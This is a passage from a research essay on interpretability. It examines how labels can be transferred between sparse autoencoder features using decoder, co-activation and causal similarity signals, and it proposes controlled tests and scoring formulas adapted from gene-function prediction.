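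This measure favours proteins with few links, because their $\sigma$ can be tiny. Suppose a protein has 2 neighbours with some function where chance predicts 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $z$ is 9.8. A protein with 30 such neighbours where chance predicts 10, with a standard deviation of 3, has a $z$ of only 6.7, although many more neighbours support the label. The interactome study therefore keeps candidates with a $z$ of at least 5, but ranks them by how far their counts exceed $\bar n+5\sigma$. The second protein then ranks first, with an excess of 5 compared with 0.96.

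For features, the shuffle should preserve how many neighbour lists each feature appears in. A hub then contributes as many votes in the shuffled data as in the real data, and the shuffle changes only which features' lists it appears in.

### Labels can favour one signal

Even with good controls, which similarity measure does best can depend on how a labelling model wrote the labels used to test it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) divides labelling methods into input-based and output-based ones. Most public labels are input-based, which favours co-activation. If two features fire on the same passages with the same strength, the labelling model receives the same excerpts for both and will probably write much the same label, even if the features affect the output differently.

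The choice of excerpts adds to this bias, because labels based only on a feature's strongest activations tend to be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues warn that nobody will notice this if the scoring text also comes from the strongest activations.

Labels based on a feature's weights favour decoder geometry over the other similarity measures. Liu and Deng calculate a feature's list of promoted tokens from its decoder direction, so two features with a decoder cosine of 1 must have identical lists. They describe the "output-centric" method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) as using much the same calculation to enrich labels that a language model writes. Those labels should therefore also favour geometry, though less strongly.

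| Evidence behind the label | Signal with a head start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the strongest activations | Co-activation | Features that fire together share excerpts |
| Tokens that the decoder direction promotes | Decoder cosine | Similar directions produce similar lists |
| Measured changes in the output | Causal profile | Label and profile come from similar experiments |

Part of each advantage is legitimate. A signal based on firing should do well at predicting trigger labels, but that alone doesn't show that co-activation is the best guide to what features do. The illegitimate part comes from using the same data twice, and we can remove much of it by measuring co-activation on one body of text and writing the labels from another.

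Depth can create a similar bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng matched mainly early features to input tokens and mainly late ones to output tokens. A test that pooled all layers would therefore take most of its clear trigger labels from early features and most of its clear effect labels from late ones. One signal might then do better on effect labels only because it works better in late layers.

One untested proposal is to sort features before labelling them, based on where in the text the evidence for a label appears. An "input" feature can be described from the tokens it fires on or those just before, and an "output" feature from the tokens that follow. A "cross" feature needs text from both sides, and an "obscure" feature is hard to describe even with both. To sort the features, a program would compare each feature's top examples, measuring how similar the words just before the peak activation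 are across examples, then doing the same for the words just after.

This would be an easy way to decide which kind of label to test on which feature, but a feature does not always promote the tokens that follow its peak activation. Birardi's rule for "say X" features has the same weakness. Some obscure features may also have a precise role that no list of tokens can express. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change a token's attention query, or how strongly later tokens attend to that token, without matching any recognisable word.

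### What a fair test would look like

The following test would compare the three signals on equal terms:

1. Choose a few thousand features from one dictionary, covering the full range of firing rates, and repeat the test in an early, a middle and a late layer.
2. Give every feature a trigger label, an effect label and a topic label, each from its own kind of evidence. Hide the labels of a fifth of the features.
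3. For each hidden feature, find the ten nearest labelled features under each signal, and let them vote by the same rule.
4. As a control, replace each neighbour with a random labelled feature from the same layer that fires about as often.
5. Score the three kinds of label separately, on text and prompts that played no part in the labels or the signals.
6. Let every signal abstain, and report how accuracy changes with the share of features that get a label.

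Matching the controls for firing rate matters because rarer features tend to have narrower labels, and a copied label can sound plausible just because it is as specific as the true one. The hub control from the previous section should be run as well, since the two controls detect different errors.

Hiding a fifth of the labels still leaves far more than anyone will have for a new dictionary. Li, Guo and colleagues found that copying labels did much worse on Llama with only 1,024 labelled features per layer. The test should therefore also run with 10% and 1% of features labelled. It should hide whole families of features as well as scattered ones, because a feature is easier to label when all its siblings have labels.

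**Trigger labels.** Comparing a copied label with the hidden one is risky because the hidden one may be wrong. It is safer to ask whether the copied label predicts when the feature fires on fresh text. Let $D$ be the accuracy of such predictions. The share of a feature's own label that survives copying is then

$$R=\frac{D_{\text{copied}}-D_{\text{control}}}{D_{\text{own}}-D_{\text{control}}}.$$

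If the feature's own label scores 0.80, the copied label 0.71 and the control 0.62, then $R$ is 0.5. When a feature's own label barely beats the control, $R$ is uninformative, so the feature is no use for comparing the signals.

The fresh text needs enough examples on which the feature fires. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. The feature has a 90% chance of never firing in a random sample of 1,000 tokens, and if it doesn't fire, the sample can't show that a label mentions only one of the two. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by using 100 activating examples per feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones.

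The non-activating examples shouldn't be too easy, either. Suppose we copy the label "fruit" to a feature that fires only on citrus. With random non-activating text, the label could be right almost every time. With sentences about apples and berries, it would wrongly predict that the feature fires on all of them, and accuracy would fall to 50%. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) challenges a feature's label with similar sentences that don't activate the feature. Label transfer needs such examples even more than ordinary labelling does, because a copied label is most likely to be wrong when the two features are siblings.

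Fresh text should also cover more than one subject, because two features that look interchangeable on one subject may not be on another. In experiments on a very small model, Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much of a feature's activation matched particular features in a second SAE, and compared the results for texts about animals and texts about families. The matches differed significantly between the two subjects in 91 of 120 tests.

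**Effect labels.** Paulo and colleagues' intervention score suits these. They change a feature while the model writes, and ask how much more likely a second model finds the label $\ell$ after reading the changed text than after reading normal text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\ell\mid\text{changed text})-\log p(\ell\mid\text{normal text})\big].$$

We would test a transfer by changing the unlabelled feature and using its neighbour's effect label as $\ell$. If the label's log-probability is −20 after normal text and −17 after changed text, the score is 3. A very strong change can make any feature look easy to describe, because the model may start repeating a few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at a fixed strength, measured by how far the change shifts the model's output probabilities.

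Topic labels need a fixed list of topics, so that "pandemics" and "disease outbreaks" count as the same answer. *State of the interactomes* counts a gene with a specific function as also having every broader function that contains it, and averages scores only over functions with more than 10 and fewer than 250 genes. With features, the first rule would give partial credit for "disasters" when the right answer is "pandemics", and the second would stop a topic as broad as "English text" from inflating the average.

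Abstaining makes the comparison harder to interpret. If one signal labels 90% of features with 50% accuracy, and another labels 20% with 80% accuracy, we can't tell which is better until we see how the first does on its most confident 20%. Causal profiles will abstain most often, because most features appear in few attribution graphs or none. It would be sensible to report results both for all features and for those that have neighbours under every signal.

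Such a test wouldn't have to be large. Suppose two signals differ in accuracy by 5 percentage points, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of features. With 1,000 features, the difference would be 2.9 standard errors, although the test would need more features if many belong to the same families. Checking five trigger labels for each feature (one from each signal, the feature's own and a control) would cost about $29 in total at Paulo and colleagues' price for detection. Measuring the causal profiles would cost far more than the scoring.

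The web application that accompanies *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* already shows how often each child feature in a family fires with its parent, along with scores for how well labels predict activation. Scoring the parent's label on the child's activations would provide a small test of how well labels transfer between features that co-activate.

### Is a label more reliable when the signals agree?

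If a feature's decoder neighbours and co-activation neighbours both suggest the label "legal text", we would trust that label more, but how much more depends on whether the two signals have the same errors. Suppose there are 20 possible topics, and decoder neighbours give the right one for 70% of features and co-activation neighbours for 60%. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong topics, the two signals agree on about 43% of features, and 98.5% of those shared labels are right.

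Suppose instead that the two signals are both right on 45% of features and give the same wrong topic on 15%. Each signal is as accurate as before, but only 75% of the labels they agree on are right, which is hardly better than using decoder neighbours alone. Hubs could cause such shared mistakes, and so could a dictionary that mixes correlated concepts into the same directions.

Causal similarity is especially likely to repeat what the other two signals say. Suvorikova and colleagues define it by deleting each feature in turn and comparing the changes in the output, input by input. If the rest of the model is linear, with the matrix $J$ turning activations into outputs, they prove that

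$$s_{\text{causal}}(i,j)=\rho(i,j)\cdot\frac{(Jd_i)\cdot(Jd_j)}{\lVert Jd_i\rVert\,\lVert Jd_j\rVert}.$$

The first factor is activation similarity, and the second is the cosine between the decoder directions after the model has transformed them. Causal similarity measured input by input therefore can't exceed activation similarity. Features T and C in the constructed example had the same effect on the output but shared only 5 of their 50 tokens, so their similarity is 0.1 by this measure. It is 1 if their *average* effects are compared, as in that example. The choice of version matters when causal similarity is used as a third piece of evidence, because the input-by-input version partly counts co-activation twice.

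Methods from biology suggest learning how much weight each signal deserves. GeneMANIA combines several gene networks into one, with larger weights for the networks that better connect genes already known to share a function. For features, we could use pairs whose labels we know to fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a label may pass from $g$ to $f$:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1c+w_2\phi+w_3s)}}.$$

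Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\phi$ the phi coefficient and $s$ the similarity of causal profiles. With invented weights of $w_1=3$ and $w_2=w_3=2$, and $b=-3$, a pair with $c=0.8$, $\phi=0.5$ and $s=0.3$ has a probability of 0.73. If $\phi$ were 0, the probability would be 0.5.

Fitted weights can differ between trigger, effect and topic labels, whereas ADAG's harmonic mean applies the same rule everywhere. They also show how much a signal adds once we know the others. If $w_3$ falls to nearly zero when $c$ and $\phi$ are in the formula, causal profiles add little for that kind of label. The formula should also include firing rates and the number of lists in which $g$ appears, or the weights will include the hub effect. Pairs without causal profiles need a separate formula that leaves out $s$.

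The resulting probability is a usable confidence measure only if it is calibrated. Among held-out transfers with a probability of about 0.8, roughly 80% should be correct. Calibration has to be checked separately for each dictionary, since the link between geometry and co-activation changes with the training method.

A feature's label can also draw on evidence from the feature itself. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Combining guilt-by-association and guilt-by-profiling to predict Saccharomyces cerevisiae gene function*, combined a yeast gene's associations with evidence from the gene's own characteristics. For a feature, this would mean combining its neighbours' vote with the tokens that its own encoder and decoder directions point to. But GeneMANIA, which also weighted its networks, did worse than a simple count of functions on the disease-gene task. Pavlidis and colleagues proposed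 that biologists spend less effort on small improvements to algorithms and more on finding out which data yield new insights. For features, that means checking that each signal beats the hub control by itself before tuning the weights.
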